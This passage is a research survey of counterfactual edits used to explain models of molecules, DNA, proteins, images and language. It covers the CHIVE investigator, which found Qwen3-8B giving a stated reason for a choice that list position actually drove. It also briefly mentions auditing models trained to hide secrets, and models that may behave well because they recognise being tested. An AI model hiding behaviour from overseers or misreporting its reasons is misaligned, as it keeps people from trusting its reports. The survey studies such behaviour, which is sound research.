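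Coloring methods can be tested on cases with a known answer. *Benchmarks for interpretation of QSAR models* includes an artificial property in which nitrogen atoms count as positive and oxygen atoms as negative. If each counts as one, a molecule with two nitrogens and one oxygen has a value of 1, and a correct coloring gives each nitrogen a score of 1, the oxygen −1 and every other atom 0. A wrong color doesn't necessarily mean that the coloring method failed, because the model may not have learned the rule.

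### Removing bonds

Other methods look for a group of bonds that decides the output by learning a mask over the connections in a graph instead of the pixels in an image. GNNExplainer, from 2019, searches for a small part of the graph that is enough to produce the same prediction. CF-GNNExplainer, from 2021, searches for the fewest connections whose removal changes the prediction.

Both methods are for graphs in general, including social networks, where deleting a connection still leaves a valid graph. Wellawatte, Seshadri and White (2022), in *Model agnostic generation of counterfactual explanations for molecules*, object that most operations on connections would violate valency in a molecule. This is a bigger problem for adding bonds than for deleting them, because hydrogen atoms can usually fill the gaps that deletion leaves. But deletion can break a molecule into fragments, and it can't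 show that a compound would become toxic if it gained a certain group.

### Generating possible neighbors

Wellawatte and colleagues avoid impossible molecules by using SELFIES, a string notation in which every string stands for a molecule with permissible valencies. Their method, MMACE (Molecular Model Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations), searches for minimal edits using only queries:

1. Write the original molecule in SELFIES.
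2. Insert, delete or replace one or two symbols at random, and repeat this to get 3,000 altered molecules.
3. Run the model on all of them and keep those with a different prediction.
4. Sort these into groups of similar molecules.
5. From each group, return the molecule most similar to the original.

To measure similarity, the software lists the small fragments around each atom and calculates:

Tanimoto similarity = fragments in both molecules ÷ fragments in either molecule

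If one molecule has 20 different fragments, another has 22 and they share 18, the similarity is 18 ÷ 24 = 0.75.

One published example is a molecule with a carboxylic acid group, which also makes vinegar sour. A random forest predicted that the molecule would not cross the blood–brain barrier, which keeps many substances in the blood out of the brain. MMACE returned three similar molecules that the model predicted would cross. Two lacked the acid group, and the third had an alcohol in its place and extra carbon chains. Wellawatte and colleagues conclude that the acid group is the reason for the prediction.

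The three edits support the same conclusion, so together they are better evidence than a single edit would be. The alcohol edit is the weakest because the longer carbon chains could have flipped the prediction.

When a model predicts a quantity such as solubility rather than a class, the experimenter chooses how much the prediction must change for a molecule to count as a counterfactual. Wellawatte and colleagues required a tenfold change in predicted solubility.

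The results depend heavily on how many symbols MMACE may change and which ones it may use. Changing a single symbol can produce quite a different molecule. With three changes, most results were too dissimilar to be useful, and with five, almost none resembled the original. When the researchers allowed every symbol in the training data, the best edit for solubility included a copper ion, and MMACE could change the prediction just by giving atoms an electric charge. They therefore recommend nine common elements and almost no charged atoms, though they admit this choice is subjective. The restriction makes the edits easier for a chemist to read, but it also hides some odd behavior of the model.

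A molecule with correct valencies may still be unstable or impossible to make. MMACE can instead take its candidates from PubChem, a database of known compounds. For the cancer drug Gleevec, this found compounds that flipped the prediction, but they were less similar to the original than generated molecules usually are.

Other researchers have since used MMACE's software on a network that predicts whether compounds cause cancer. In an example from *A graph neural network approach for molecule carcinogenicity prediction*, removing an iodine atom lowered the predicted risk and adding a nitroso group raised it. Toxicologists already associated both iodine and the nitroso group with DNA damage, so the network had apparently learned real signs of toxicity.

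### Editing with a diffusion model

Random changes can miss a good edit, particularly when it requires several coordinated changes. Bechtoldt and Bender (2025), in *Graph Diffusion Counterfactual Explanation*, used a diffusion model to make the changes instead. Sidney Bender also worked on the image methods SCE and DiDAE. The extended version, which Bechtoldt and Bender (2026), in *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable*, call GDCE-I, can change atoms, bonds and types of bond. There is no such thing as a slightly noisy carbon atom, so "noise" here means random swaps of one atom or bond type for another. The method works like this:

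1. Label a collection of molecules with the probed network's own predictions, and train a diffusion model to generate molecules with a given label.
2. Add noise to the original molecule in steps and save every version.
3. Work backwards through these versions and record random numbers that make the diffusion model recreate the original exactly.
4. Start again from a slightly noisy version and remove the noise with the same random numbers, but ask for the other label.
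5. If the network's output doesn't flip, start from a noisier version.

Reusing the random numbers helps to keep the molecule similar. At each position, the diffusion model chooses the option with the highest total of:

log(probability of the option) + recorded random number

Suppose a position can be carbon or nitrogen, with recorded numbers of 0.5 and 1.0 respectively (all the values here are invented). With the original label, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, so the totals are 0.28 and −0.61, and the atom is carbon. If the new label changes the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the totals are 0.14 and −0.20, and the atom is still carbon. If it changes them to 0.4 and 0.6, the totals are −0.42 and 0.49, and the atom becomes nitrogen. The atom changes only if the new label shifts the probabilities at that position enough.

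Bechtoldt and Bender compared GDCE-I with five other methods on a network that predicts whether a compound causes mutations. As with SCE, they checked whether each edit also flipped the prediction of a second network trained to imitate the first. The percentages are shares of all attempts, and each column adds a requirement to the one before it.

| Method | Flipped the network | Also flipped the imitation | Also chemically possible |
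|---|---|---|---|
| CF² | 62.2% | 51.0% | 50.8% |
| C2Explainer | 68.8% | 55.8% | 0.2% |
| XPlore | 92.2% | 58.6% | 5.0% |
| UCExplainer | 15.8% | 14.8% | 8.8% |
| D4Explainer | 13.8% | 13.2% | 12.0% |
| GDCE-I | 97.0% | 88.6% | 74.4% |

XPlore has a high flip rate, but it performs less well when its edits are checked for chemical validity. XPlore, C2Explainer and D4Explainer can add bonds but can't specify their type, so the researchers made every added bond a single bond, the type least likely to violate valency. Nearly all of CF²'s robust edits passed the check because it only deletes bonds. But it kept only about 40% of the original bonds, and a molecule broken into fragments can still pass.

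In a second collection, the network had to detect a benzene ring, a ring of six carbon atoms. Only 36.0% of GDCE-I's attempts met all three requirements, and none of CF²'s did. CF² keeps the original type of every remaining bond, so a broken ring probably still contains bonds that can exist only in a complete ring.

GDCE-I's edits also made sense to chemists. A nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygens) attached to a benzene ring is a well-known warning sign that a compound may cause mutations, and 87% of compounds with this combination do. The researchers selected 116 such molecules that the network had classified as mutagenic, and GDCE-I flipped the prediction for 115 of them. Of these edits, 93.0% altered the combination. One moved the nitro group off the ring, and another replaced its nitrogen with sulfur. However, only 72.2% of the edits were chemically possible.

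The recorded random numbers made little difference to these results. Without them, the method flipped every prediction and kept slightly more of the bonds, and 80.4% of its attempts both flipped the prediction and gave a chemically possible molecule, compared with 81.6% with them. Most of the advantage over the other methods therefore seems to come from the diffusion model. Pushing more strongly toward the new label raised the flip rate from 74.0% to 99.8%, but lowered the share of flips that gave a possible molecule from 85.2% to 77.6%.

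Bechtoldt and Bender point out that their edits don't describe a molecule's three-dimensional shape, which often determines how a drug binds. They also don't expect the method to be worthwhile for graphs with few rules, since it requires a new diffusion model for each collection.

### Pairs that chemists have measured

An edit shows what the model would predict for a different compound, not how that compound would behave. Chemists can often check this with matched molecular pairs, which are compounds that differ in one place. If a laboratory has measured both compounds, an experimenter can compare two differences:

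measured effect = measured activity of B − measured activity of A

predicted effect = f(B) − f(A)

An activity cliff is a pair of molecules with very similar structures but very different activities. Suppose adding one small group makes a drug 100 times weaker, lowering its activity from 8 to 6 on a logarithmic scale. A model that predicts 7.3 and 7.1 is off by only 0.7 and 1.1, but it predicts an effect of −0.2 instead of −2. An accurate explanation of this model would mislead a chemist into thinking that the group hardly matters.

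*Benchmarking molecular feature attribution methods with activity cliffs* uses such pairs to test atom coloring. It finds the largest structure the two compounds share. The atoms outside that structure should account for the difference in activity. Coloring tended to work better with older kinds of model than with graph networks. The test evaluates the model and the coloring method together, since even a perfect method can't find a cliff that the model has missed.

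### Changing DNA one letter at a time

DNA is easier to alter, because replacing any letter with one of the other three always gives a possible sequence. In silico mutagenesis tries every such replacement in a region, one at a time, and records how the model's output changes. A region of 200 letters therefore takes 600 queries, plus one for the original sequence.

*Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to AlphaGenome, a Google DeepMind network that reads about a million letters of DNA and predicts thousands of laboratory measurements, such as how active a gene is in a certain tissue. Scoring one change takes less than a second on a single chip, so trying every replacement in a region of 200 letters takes at most ten minutes. Doing the same for the full million could take nearly five weeks.

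One of the regions studied was in the gene U2SURP. When a cell uses a gene, it makes an RNA copy, then splices the copy by cutting out some sections and joining the rest. The DNA letters that most affected AlphaGenome's splicing predictions formed short sequences that biologists already recognize as splicing signals.

AlphaGenome correctly predicted that the gene APOL4 is less active in a natural variant where C replaces A. Mutagenesis of the surrounding letters suggested that the variant destroys a splicing signal, which gives biologists a specific explanation to test.

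AlphaGenome's training should make mutated DNA more familiar to it. The final network learned to reproduce earlier networks' outputs on randomly mutated sequences, much as a text classifier can train on reviews with missing words. But the earlier networks had learned from unmutated reference DNA, so their outputs on mutated sequences were predictions rather than measurements.

Natural variants provide a better check, because researchers can estimate their real effects from people who carry them. For 17,675 variants that affect gene activity, the rank correlation between AlphaGenome's predictions and the observed effects was 0.50. It dropped to 0.10 when Avsec and colleagues compared only the sizes of the effects. The model is much better at predicting whether a variant raises or lowers a gene's activity than at predicting the size of the change, so the heights of the peaks in a mutagenesis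 map may also be unreliable. Predictions were also less accurate for variants far from the gene.

### Altering a protein's binding site

Programs such as AlphaFold 3 predict a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids. Newer programs can also predict where a drug or other small molecule will sit on the protein, which researchers call co-folding. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) tested whether these predictions depend on the physical forces between the molecules.

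They started with CDK2, a protein that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. In the computer, they replaced all 11 amino acids in contact with ATP in three different ways:

- with glycine, the smallest amino acid, which removes most of what held ATP in place
- with phenylalanine, which is bulky and fills the pocket
- with amino acids of very different size and polarity

AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1 each predicted structures for the altered proteins. With glycine, all four programs still put ATP in its original position. With phenylalanine, RoseTTAFold All-Atom and Chai-1 kept ATP entirely inside the filled pocket, and several of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms. The other two programs moved ATP somewhat but still favored the pocket. The third change did not drive ATP out either.

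CDK2 with ATP was in the programs' training data, so the researchers repeated the test with a drug-like molecule on another protein, MEK1, that was not. Three of the four programs placed the molecule in almost the same position after every change. RoseTTAFold All-Atom had not placed it correctly even in the unaltered protein.

AlphaFold 3 was then run on 285 proteins with known binding positions. Among its high-confidence predictions, 78% were correct for the unaltered proteins. The changes affected its predictions, but often too little. AlphaFold 3 still put the small molecule in the original position in 42% to 52% of cases.

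No laboratory had measured these altered proteins, so Masters and colleagues simulated the physical forces to estimate how likely binding was. They also altered glucose, which binds to a different protein, by adding methyl groups that block its contacts.

| Test | Change | Simulated probability of binding |
|---|---|---|
| ATP on CDK2 | None | 0.61 |
| ATP on CDK2 | Glycine | 0.42 |
| ATP on CDK2 | Phenylalanine | 0.00 |
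| ATP on CDK2 | Dissimilar amino acids | 0.00 |
| Glucose | None | 0.91 |
| Glucose | One methyl group | 0.81 |
| Glucose | Two methyl groups | 0.06 |
| Glucose | Three or more | 0.00 |

According to the simulation, ATP would often still bind after the glycine change, so that result is much weaker evidence against the programs. The other two changes to CDK2 provide stronger evidence. The simulation also changes the interpretation of the glucose test. Chai-1 moved the sugar out of the pocket after the first methyl group was added. Masters and colleagues describe this as the expected response, but according to their own simulation the sugar should usually have stayed. Boltz-1 made the opposite mistake and left the sugar near the pocket even after they had added all the methyl groups.

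Another test replaced the negatively charged part of ATP with positively charged groups, which the pocket should repel. AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 partly moved the molecule once it had three positive charges, while the other two models' predictions hardly changed.

Masters and colleagues suggest a plausible reason for this. Most of these programs look up similar proteins in a database and use their sequences and structures as additional input. If only 11 amino acids change, the search probably returns the same proteins, so the program still receives information about the original pocket. Similarly, an inpainter can restore the part of a photograph that an experimenter has removed.

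### Later tests of structure predictors

Later studies support the concern that these programs rely heavily on known structures. PREreview's *Have protein-ligand cofolding methods moved beyond memorisation?* summarizes a comparison on 2,600 protein complexes, in which AlphaFold 3 and three similar programs were considerably less accurate on complexes unlike their training data.

In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) made changes throughout 200 proteins instead of just in the binding site. They replaced between 5% and 70% of the amino acids in each protein, choosing replacements that should be especially disruptive. Even with 40% replaced, AlphaFold 3 on average predicted the same overall fold for single-chain proteins. With 20% replaced, its average confidence score was 0.62, above the usual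 threshold of 0.6 for a reliable prediction.

ESMFold, which doesn't look up related proteins, responded much more strongly than AlphaFold 3. For one protein with 40% of its amino acids replaced, the similarity to the original prediction was 0.29 with ESMFold and 0.75 with AlphaFold 3. A score of 1 means identical, and 0.5 is the cutoff for the same fold. This fits Masters and colleagues' explanation, although the two programs differ in other ways too. Feldman and colleagues caution that a larger response isn't necessarily more accurate, since nobody has measured most of these altered proteins.

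Predictions for smaller changes can be compared with measured structures. *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure* (2026) reports that AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2, the successor to Boltz-1, have limited accuracy in predicting how replacing one amino acid deforms a protein. They do particularly badly on the mutations with the strongest effects.

The best evidence on the other side concerns how strongly a drug acts rather than where it binds. Boltz-2 can predict the concentration of a drug needed to block a protein. Suenaga and Okimoto (2026), in *Benchmarking Boltz-2 for relative kinase-inhibitor interaction patterns*, compared these predictions with laboratory measurements for cancer-related proteins and their mutants. The predicted and measured effects of the mutations correlated at 0.72. One mutation that makes the protein ABL1 resistant to the drug dasatinib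 raised the required concentration about 2,100-fold in the laboratory and 63-fold in the prediction. For ponatinib, which still works against this mutant, the increases were about fivefold and threefold. Boltz-2 correctly predicted which drug the mutation would weaken more, but it greatly underestimated the larger effect.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones, because they concern a different output and mutations that occur in real patients. They don't show that Boltz-2 calculates physical forces. According to *Benchmarking open-source tools for in silico antiviral drug discovery* (2026), Boltz-2 trained on 1.2 million measurements of how strongly small molecules bind to proteins. Those measurements may have included well-known drugs and resistance mutations. Mutations first measured after Boltz-2's training would provide a stricter test.

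## How do text, images and molecules compare?

Probes follow the same logic for every kind of data, but good altered inputs are much easier to produce and check for some kinds than for others.

| | Natural unit | Rules an altered input must obey | Source of realistic alternatives | Who or what can check plausibility | Can anyone measure the true answer outside the model? | Most common error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
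| Text | Word or sentence | Grammar, though models accept any string | Crowd workers or a language model | Any fluent reader | Partly: readers can judge the edited text | The edit changes more than one thing |
| Images | Patch or visible feature | None: any grid of pixels is an image | Inpainter or diffusion model | People, or software that compares the edit with real photographs | Rarely: people can label the edit, but the scene never existed | The change is invisible, or the generator added it |
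| Molecules | Atom, bond or chemical group | Valency | Random edits, a diffusion model or a database of compounds | Software for valency, chemists for stability | Yes, if a laboratory can make the compound | The molecule can't exist, or nobody can make it |

### Rules, measurements and visible changes

Molecules must follow the strictest rules of the three, but a computer can check whether they do. In one test, *MPGE* (2026) returned only fragments that had passed checks by RDKit, a widely used chemistry program. No program can check as reliably whether an edited review makes sense or an edited face looks natural.

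Molecules also allow the best independent check of a model's predictions. If a model predicts that removing a nitro group makes a compound safe, a chemist can make the new compound and test it. This takes time and money, and Masters and colleagues had to rely on a simulation for their altered proteins. An edited chest X-ray can't be checked this way, because the patient it shows doesn't exist. Text is in between. If the question is how positive a review sounds, readers' reactions are the correct answer, so Abraham and colleagues could pay people to rate the edited versions.

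A laboratory result tests the model, though, not the probe. If the compound without the nitro group turns out to be just as dangerous, the model was wrong about the chemistry, but the probe may still have correctly identified the nitro group as what drove the model's prediction.

Of the three, only images can change smoothly. This makes it easier to search for a counterfactual, but the search can end at a change too faint to see. A word or an atom can't change by 1%, so anyone who compares the original with the edited version can find the edit.

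Text edits are the easiest to read and probably the hardest to confine to one factor, because a single word conveys several things at once. Changing "nurse" to "surgeon" alters the job, the likely income and the gender many readers will imagine. Images and molecules have the same problem to a lesser degree. For example, an image generator may add a beard while darkening the hair.

### Does the best method stay the best?

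Most studies that ran the same attribution methods on several kinds of data found that the methods' ranking by faithfulness changed from one kind to another. Experimenters may therefore need different methods for different kinds of data.

*M4* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) compared six methods on nine image classifiers and five text models. The fairest comparison is between the four image classifiers that are transformers, the type of network behind most language models, and the text models, which are all transformers. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, beat integrated gradients on three of the four image transformers but came last on all five text models. Li and colleagues suspect that it is hard to choose the right amount of noise for word embeddings. BT, a method designed for transformers, was the best on all four image transformers but on only one of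 the text models.

The ranking of the methods also changed between similar models. Integrated gradients did better than the other two methods tested on two ResNet image classifiers, but not on a third. A difference between one image model and one text model may therefore have little to do with images and text.

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, ranked methods by ten measures of faithfulness on six image tasks, four text tasks and two tasks with tables of data. Six existing methods ran on all of them. This is how often each had the best average rank of the six:

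| Method | Image tasks | Text tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 1 |
| KernelSHAP | 2 | 0 |
| Occlusion | 1 | 3 |
| LIME, DeepLIFT or plain gradients | 0 | 0 |

Occlusion seems better suited to text than to images, but the researchers removed one token at a time from text and covered squares 50 pixels wide in images. LIME and KernelSHAP had only 10 samples per explanation, far fewer than usual, so their results are weak evidence of how well they can perform. Guo and colleagues' own method came first or joint first on all 12 tasks, but it had an advantage because it trains a separate network for each task to produce explanations that score well on this kind of test.

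Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, found a clever way to present the same objects as two kinds of data. They began with black-and-white silhouettes of artificial birds, made of parts such as a beak and wings. They then followed each outline and recorded its distance from the bird's center, which turned the picture into a time series (a sequence of measurements). Removing a wing from the picture also changes the matching stretch of the series. In both versions, they took a part's true importance to be the drop in the model's output when that part is missing. They also tested a table with three columns of numbers. A score of 1 means that an explanation distributes importance exactly as the true answer does:

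| Method | Silhouettes | Time series | Table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.378 | not tested | 0.980 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.380 | not tested | 0.642 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.522 | not tested |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.442 | 0.560 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.007 | 0.601 |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that different families of methods suit different data, but two of the most striking numbers have a simpler explanation. KernelSHAP probably scored 0.007 because it treated every point in a series of up to 1,251 points as a separate unit. A related method that used longer stretches of the series as units got 0.424. For the table, the researchers defined a column's true importance as the change in output when its value drops by one of 100 small steps. For such a small step, the change is almost exactly proportional to the gradient, so the test practically guaranteed that plain gradients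 would score best.

The ranking of methods also depends on the measure. A second measure checks whether the explanation highlights relevant pixels more than random ones. By this measure, LIME was the best method on the silhouettes, with 0.932, while plain gradients scored 0.500, no better than chance. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) found the same problem in a larger comparison of 17 methods by 20 measures, covering 7,560 combinations of method, model, data and measure. It warns that conflicting measures can make rankings unreliable.

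None of the comparisons by Li, Guo or Miró-Nicolau includes molecules, and neither does the benchmark tool in *MUPPET XAI*, which covers images, tables and time series. Chemists have separate tests, such as *B-XAIC Dataset* (2025), in which the atoms and bonds that determine the answer are known. Here too, the choice of unit affected the ranking. On four tasks that involved bonds, gradient methods did not always beat methods that extract a piece of the molecule, probably because an extracted piece includes its bonds, while gradient methods often concentrate on atoms.

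One ranking did hold across kinds of data, but it concerns only how accurately methods estimate the joint effects of several units from a limited number of queries. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) compared such methods on 54 datasets, which included tables, images, text, and molecules that may cause mutations. Its method, ProxySHAP, relies on decision trees, as ProxySPEX does, and was generally more accurate than its competitors on every kind of data. *PolySHAP* (2026), which adds joint effects to KernelSHAP's regression, also improved the estimates of Shapley values for tables, images and text.

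This consistency makes sense, because an estimator's only inputs are which units are present and the model's output, so the arithmetic is the same for words and atoms. The number of units did matter. ProxySHAP has an optional step that corrects the trees' errors, and Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 units, because with more units it can add more noise than it removes. But an accurate estimate of a Shapley value can still be misleading if the replacement values were poor, and that problem does depend on the kind of data.

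### Does the answer depend on the picture?

Many models now take both an image and text as input, and a correct answer doesn't show that the model used the image. Suppose someone shows a model a photograph of a banana and asks, "What color is the banana?" The model could get the answer "yellow" from the photograph or from the word "banana" in the question.

The simplest probe is to leave out the picture. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *MIRAGE*, did this with four leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, on six widely used tests of visual understanding. They calculated:

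mirage score = accuracy without the pictures ÷ accuracy with them

Without the pictures, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Individual tests ranged from 60% to 99%, with medical tests near the top. These figures include lucky guesses. On questions with four options, a model that is right 80% of the time with pictures would keep about 31% of its accuracy without them by guessing at random.

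Guessing can't explain everything, though. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray test, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same test, it beat all the leading models, and radiologists by more than 10% on average. The questions' wording evidently gave away many of the answers, so a high mirage score may reflect the test more than the model.

Better questions produce a different result. *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) controlled the phrasing of its questions, and when it withheld the pictures, the accuracy of openly available models collapsed. Rewarding a small model for correct answers based on the picture improved its accuracy, including on types of data that the training had not targeted. When *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) replaced pictures with random noise, accuracy was still about 95%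 on ordinary questions but significantly lower on questions with counterintuitive answers.

The choice of replacement affects the result for a whole picture, as it does for a patch of a photograph. GPT-5.1 was less accurate when the researchers told it that there was no picture and asked it to guess than when they asked the question as if the picture were there. *Seeing without Looking* (2026) gave five models the option of answering "unknown". None chose it when there was no picture, but two chose it about 80% of the time when the picture contained heavy noise. The other three still almost never did. Testing only with the picture missing would have suggested that none of the five could recognize when it lacked evidence.

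Getting the same answer after blanking the picture also doesn't prove that the model ignored it. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares a model's responses with and without the picture, but treats the comparison only as indirect evidence. A model that answers "yellow" both times may still have used the picture when it had one, because the picture and the word "banana" may each be enough to produce that answer.

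A picture that contradicts the expected answer can show whether a model's answer depends on the picture. If the photograph shows a blue banana and the model still answers "yellow", the photograph didn't determine the answer. *Seeing without Looking* ran a similar test by replacing an object with a different one and asking whether the original was there. The right answer was always "no", but six models answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases. Qwen3-VL made this error more often in its 32-billion-weight version (35%) than in its 4-billion-weight version (27%), so a larger model is not necessarily better. Some of these errors could come from a general tendency to answer "yes". A few questions about objects that nothing in the scene suggests would reveal that tendency.

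A yes-or-no answer can also hide a real effect. *Seeing without Looking* notes that a model's internal support for an answer may weaken considerably without changing the answer. If the model's probabilities are available, the experimenter should record them too.

*What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) studied when a model needs the picture by interfering with its internal activity. Cutting off access to the picture partway through an answer reduced accuracy if the model had not yet named the property in question. Replacing the internal data from the picture with data from an altered picture moved the answer toward the altered content. These results are stronger evidence than queries alone can provide that the picture matters while the model is writing.

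### How much comes from each input?

Researchers also try to measure how much the picture and the text each contribute to the output. Separate scores may not be enough, because one input can reverse the effect of the other. *Rethinking Explainability in the Era of Multimodal AI* (2025) gives an example with sound instead of pictures: positive words spoken in a sarcastic voice. Suppose the words alone score 1, the voice alone scores 0, both together score −1, and having neither scores 0. The formula for two passages gives a joint effect of −1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −2. An explanation based on the words alone would leave out this effect and suggest that the speaker was pleased.

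*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) divides credit for a model's output among the picture, the text and their joint effect. It applied this method to a commercial model on 47 published dermatology cases. When the model received more of the case description, credit shifted from the picture to the text, as one would expect if the description contained useful information.

Different methods can produce opposite results for the same model. *DocXEval* (2026) examined models that classify scanned documents from their appearance, words and layout. On one collection, up to 80% of the most important features came from the image according to one method, while integrated gradients gave most of the importance to the text. Occlusion's results were closer to the first method's. On two other collections, occlusion and integrated gradients both gave the image very little importance. Counting the most important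 features also makes the result depend on how finely each input is divided, since a page cut into more patches has more features that could be counted.

*VTK-Bench* (2026) found much better agreement between its own two methods of estimating how far models rely on the picture, the text and prior knowledge. The two methods' rankings of the models correlated at 0.991 for the picture, 0.900 for the text and 0.964 for prior knowledge. But both scores come from the same benchmark, and two methods can rank models alike and still share a bias. When methods disagree about a document, a more direct test is to blank the whole image and keep the text, then blank the text and keep the image. This takes only two additional queries, and the result doesn't depend on the number of patches or words.

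## Can changed prompts explain what language models say and do?

Since a language model's answers vary from run to run, the experimenter chooses a behavior that each answer either shows or doesn't, and compares how often it occurs before and after an edit to the prompt:

effect of an edit = share of answers with the behavior after the edit − share before it

In an example from *Would this change your answer?*, Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, was asked to explain an animation script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second number, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers, typically giving it as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and left the rest of the code unchanged, the error occurred in 1 of 30 answers.

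Thirty answers give only a rough estimate of a rate. For 26 out of 30, the 95% range runs from about 70% to 95%, and for 1 out of 30 it runs from about 1% to 17%. These ranges are so far apart that chance can't plausibly explain the difference. Smaller effects are harder to detect. For 15 out of 30, the range is 33% to 67%. A behavior that occurs in 1% of answers has only a 26% chance of appearing in a batch of 30.

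### An automated investigator

Adam Karvonen and colleagues found the randomNum error with CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a system they built to look for odd behavior and explain it. It has four steps:

1. Run the model under study on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collect 30 answers to each.
2. Have a second language model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the answers and flag unexpected behavior that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behavior, and this question stays fixed from then on.
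3. Have an investigator, again usually Opus, think of possible causes and test them by editing the prompt. Each edit gets 30 new answers, and another model applies the yes-or-no question to every one. A thorough investigation includes 10 to 15 edits.
4. Have a judge model score how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and discard the investigations with low scores.

Investigators need to settle the question early, because they could make almost any edit look effective if they redefined the error after seeing the new answers.

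These are some of the edits for randomNum:

| Change to the prompt | Answers with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename them to "multiplier" and "offset" | 10% |
| Rename them to "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Rename only "max" | 17% |
| Rename only "min" | 7% |
| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |
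| Ask the model to find bugs | 43% |

The investigator concluded that Gemma relied on names that suggest an upper and a lower limit, and that the error was common only when both names suggested limits. The table supports this well and also rules out the surrounding script as a cause. The investigator rejected another idea, that Gemma was avoiding criticism of the user's code, because the error persisted when the prompt asked for bugs. But asking for bugs halved the error rate, so the names don't fully explain the error. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, and they use only the measured rates as the right answers in their tests.

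CHIVE can also check the reasons a model gives. One prompt asked Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 answers, and in its written reasoning it described the show as a big hit. The show was also first on the list. When CHIVE moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 answers.

A thorough investigation costs about $1.90 and a shorter one about $0.90, not counting the cost of running the model under study. One run on 4,714 prompts produced between 1,700 and 2,000 investigations for about $3,300. Other investigator models also produced successful investigations at less than a tenth of the cost of Opus.

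### Do tools that read a model's internal activity help?

A good explanation should help its reader predict what the model will do when the input changes. This property is called counterfactual simulatability. For example, a reader who learns that parameter names caused the randomNum error should predict that renaming the parameters will prevent it.

To test such predictions, Karvonen and colleagues turned their experiments into claims that a certain edit changes how often a behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They labeled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out the rest. For randomNum, the claim about renaming both parameters to "a" and "b" is true, and the claim about adding the comment is false. They left out the claim about asking for bugs because that edit changed the rate by 44 points.

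The gap between 15 and 50 only partly protects against sampling errors. If both rates are near 50%, the difference between two batches of 30 has a margin of error of about 25 points, so a measured change of 15 points could reflect a real change of 40. The researchers therefore repeated the experiments and kept the claims that held up, about 90% of them. They also removed edits that changed several things at once and behaviors with only a vague cause. These filters reduced the claims about Gemma from 4,433 to 1,294. The false claims are hard to spot because each one tests an idea the investigator thought worth trying.

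Claude Opus 4.8 then read each conversation and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It scored 0.814, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When it could also use one of three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labeled features, it scored between 0.808 and 0.812, so none of them helped. GPT-5.5 did not benefit either, and two of the tools made Gemini 3.1 Pro clearly worse.

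The tools' outputs usually mentioned both what the edit changed and the behavior, but hardly ever stated that one caused the other. One tool, which writes free-text descriptions, stated the connection for only 3 of 479 true claims.

The tool's descriptions could also mislead. In one conversation, a user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name that appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of a different function. Changing that default stopped the behavior. But the descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and Opus wrongly concluded that the default didn't matter. Without the tool, Opus had leaned slightly towards the right answer.

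The same kinds of tools had worked well in earlier tests, in which an auditor had to find a secret or an odd habit that researchers had trained a model to hide. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a planted secret is easier to find because it shows up as a subject that doesn't belong in the conversation. The cause of a natural behavior is usually already in the prompt, and the hard part is recognizing it as the cause.

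By design, Opus could only read the model's activity, since changing the activity or the prompt would amount to running the experiment. Anyone who can run the experiment doesn't need the prediction, so the tools would be most useful where no clean edit exists, for instance to find out whether a model behaved well because it had recognized that it was being tested without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues consider their result a bad sign for such cases, but they have not tested them.

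### Training a model to predict its own behavior

CHIVE's claims can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-8B and the roughly 50 times larger Qwen3.5-397B, to predict whether a given edit to one of their own conversations would change what they had done. Both improved substantially on new investigations, and their scores came within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's.

They also improved on a task that the training had not included. In this test, a user described a personal dispute and said who they thought was in the wrong, and the model gave its verdict. The researchers then asked the model whether it would have answered differently without the user's opinion. They already knew the right answer from sampling verdicts with and without the opinion. This is how often each model said yes:

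| Model | When the opinion had changed the verdict | When it had made little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 82% | 9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B before training | 0% | 0% |
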